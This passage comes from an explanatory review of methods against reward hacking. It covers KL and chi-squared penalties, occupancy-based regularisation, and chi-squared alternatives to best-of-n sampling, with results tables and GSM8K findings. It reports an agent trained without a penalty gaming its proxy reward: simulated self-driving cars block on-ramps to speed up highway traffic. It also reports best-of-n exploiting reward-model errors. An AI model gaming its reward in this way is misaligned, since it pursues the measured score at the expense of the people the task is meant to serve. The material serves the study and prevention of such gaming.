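| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 | 9.16 |
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 | 16.37 |
| KL, actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 | 16.81 |
| Chi-squared, actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 6.24 | 16.94 |
| KL, occupancy | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | 6.86 | – |
| Chi-squared, occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 | – |

Training on the proxy without a penalty was far worse than keeping the base policy. In the traffic simulation, for example, self-driving cars blocked the on-ramps so that highway traffic could move faster.

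In the glucose task, where the agent gives insulin to simulated diabetes patients, penalizing occupancy instead of actions mattered much more than switching from KL to chi-squared. Small changes in each dose can add up to dangerous glucose levels but barely increase a penalty on actions. In the gridworld, the choice of divergence also made a large difference. For the language model, each answer is a single decision, so action and occupancy penalties are equivalent. The chi-squared penalty's advantage there was 0.13, less than the standard deviation of 0.27 across the KL runs.

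KL did better than chi-squared in the pandemic experiment when the occupancy penalty ignored actions, scoring −10.24 against −10.68, and this version of the penalty gave the best pandemic result. Each figure is for the penalty coefficient that produced the most true reward, which designers could not have chosen without knowing the hidden cost. But Laidlaw and colleagues found that chi-squared and occupancy penalties worked well over a wider range of coefficients, which makes a good choice more likely. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on the same correlation assumption.

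Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, apply a chi-squared penalty to training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. They prove that the amount of data needed to match a given policy depends on that policy's mean density ratio, which is 1 + χ². Methods that are not conservative enough need data that covers every policy they might produce, including those that exploit errors in the learned reward.

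### Best-of-n with an imperfect reward model

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, study the case where the reward model has a known root-mean-square error ε under the base model. Drawing more answers makes a good one more likely to appear, but it also makes the reward model more likely to overrate a bad one.

For best-of-n without ties, the mean squared density ratio is n²/(2n − 1), so the second-moment bound limits the average error on the chosen answer to ε·n/√(2n − 1). With rewards between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.05, this limit is 0.11 for ten draws and 0.35 for 100. For 1,000 draws it exceeds 1, the largest possible error, so the bound is no use. Huang and colleagues prove that in some cases the loss does grow at about this rate, the square root of n.

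Their alternative to best-of-n estimates a threshold λ from a batch of answers, then accepts each new answer with a probability proportional to max(0, r̂ − λ), where r̂ is the answer's estimated reward. This approximates the best policy under a chi-squared penalty, and extra draws improve the approximation without making selection stricter. With the right penalty, the method's loss compared with a well-covered policy shrinks in proportion to ε, while the loss of best-of-n can shrink only as ε^(2/3), even with the best n.

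Huang and colleagues tested both methods on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, using several base models and an open reward model. As the number of draws n grew, the accuracy of best-of-n rose and then fell, although the reward model's scores for its answers stayed high. The alternative kept its accuracy. Because the problems have correct answers, the experiment measures the true goal directly, without relying on a second reward model. Designers still have to choose the penalty strength, which depends on an error they may not know.

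None of these language-model experiments used a quantilizer, but the last method needs only a small change to become one. It would accept every answer above the threshold with the same probability, and set the threshold so that a fraction q of the base model's answers pass.
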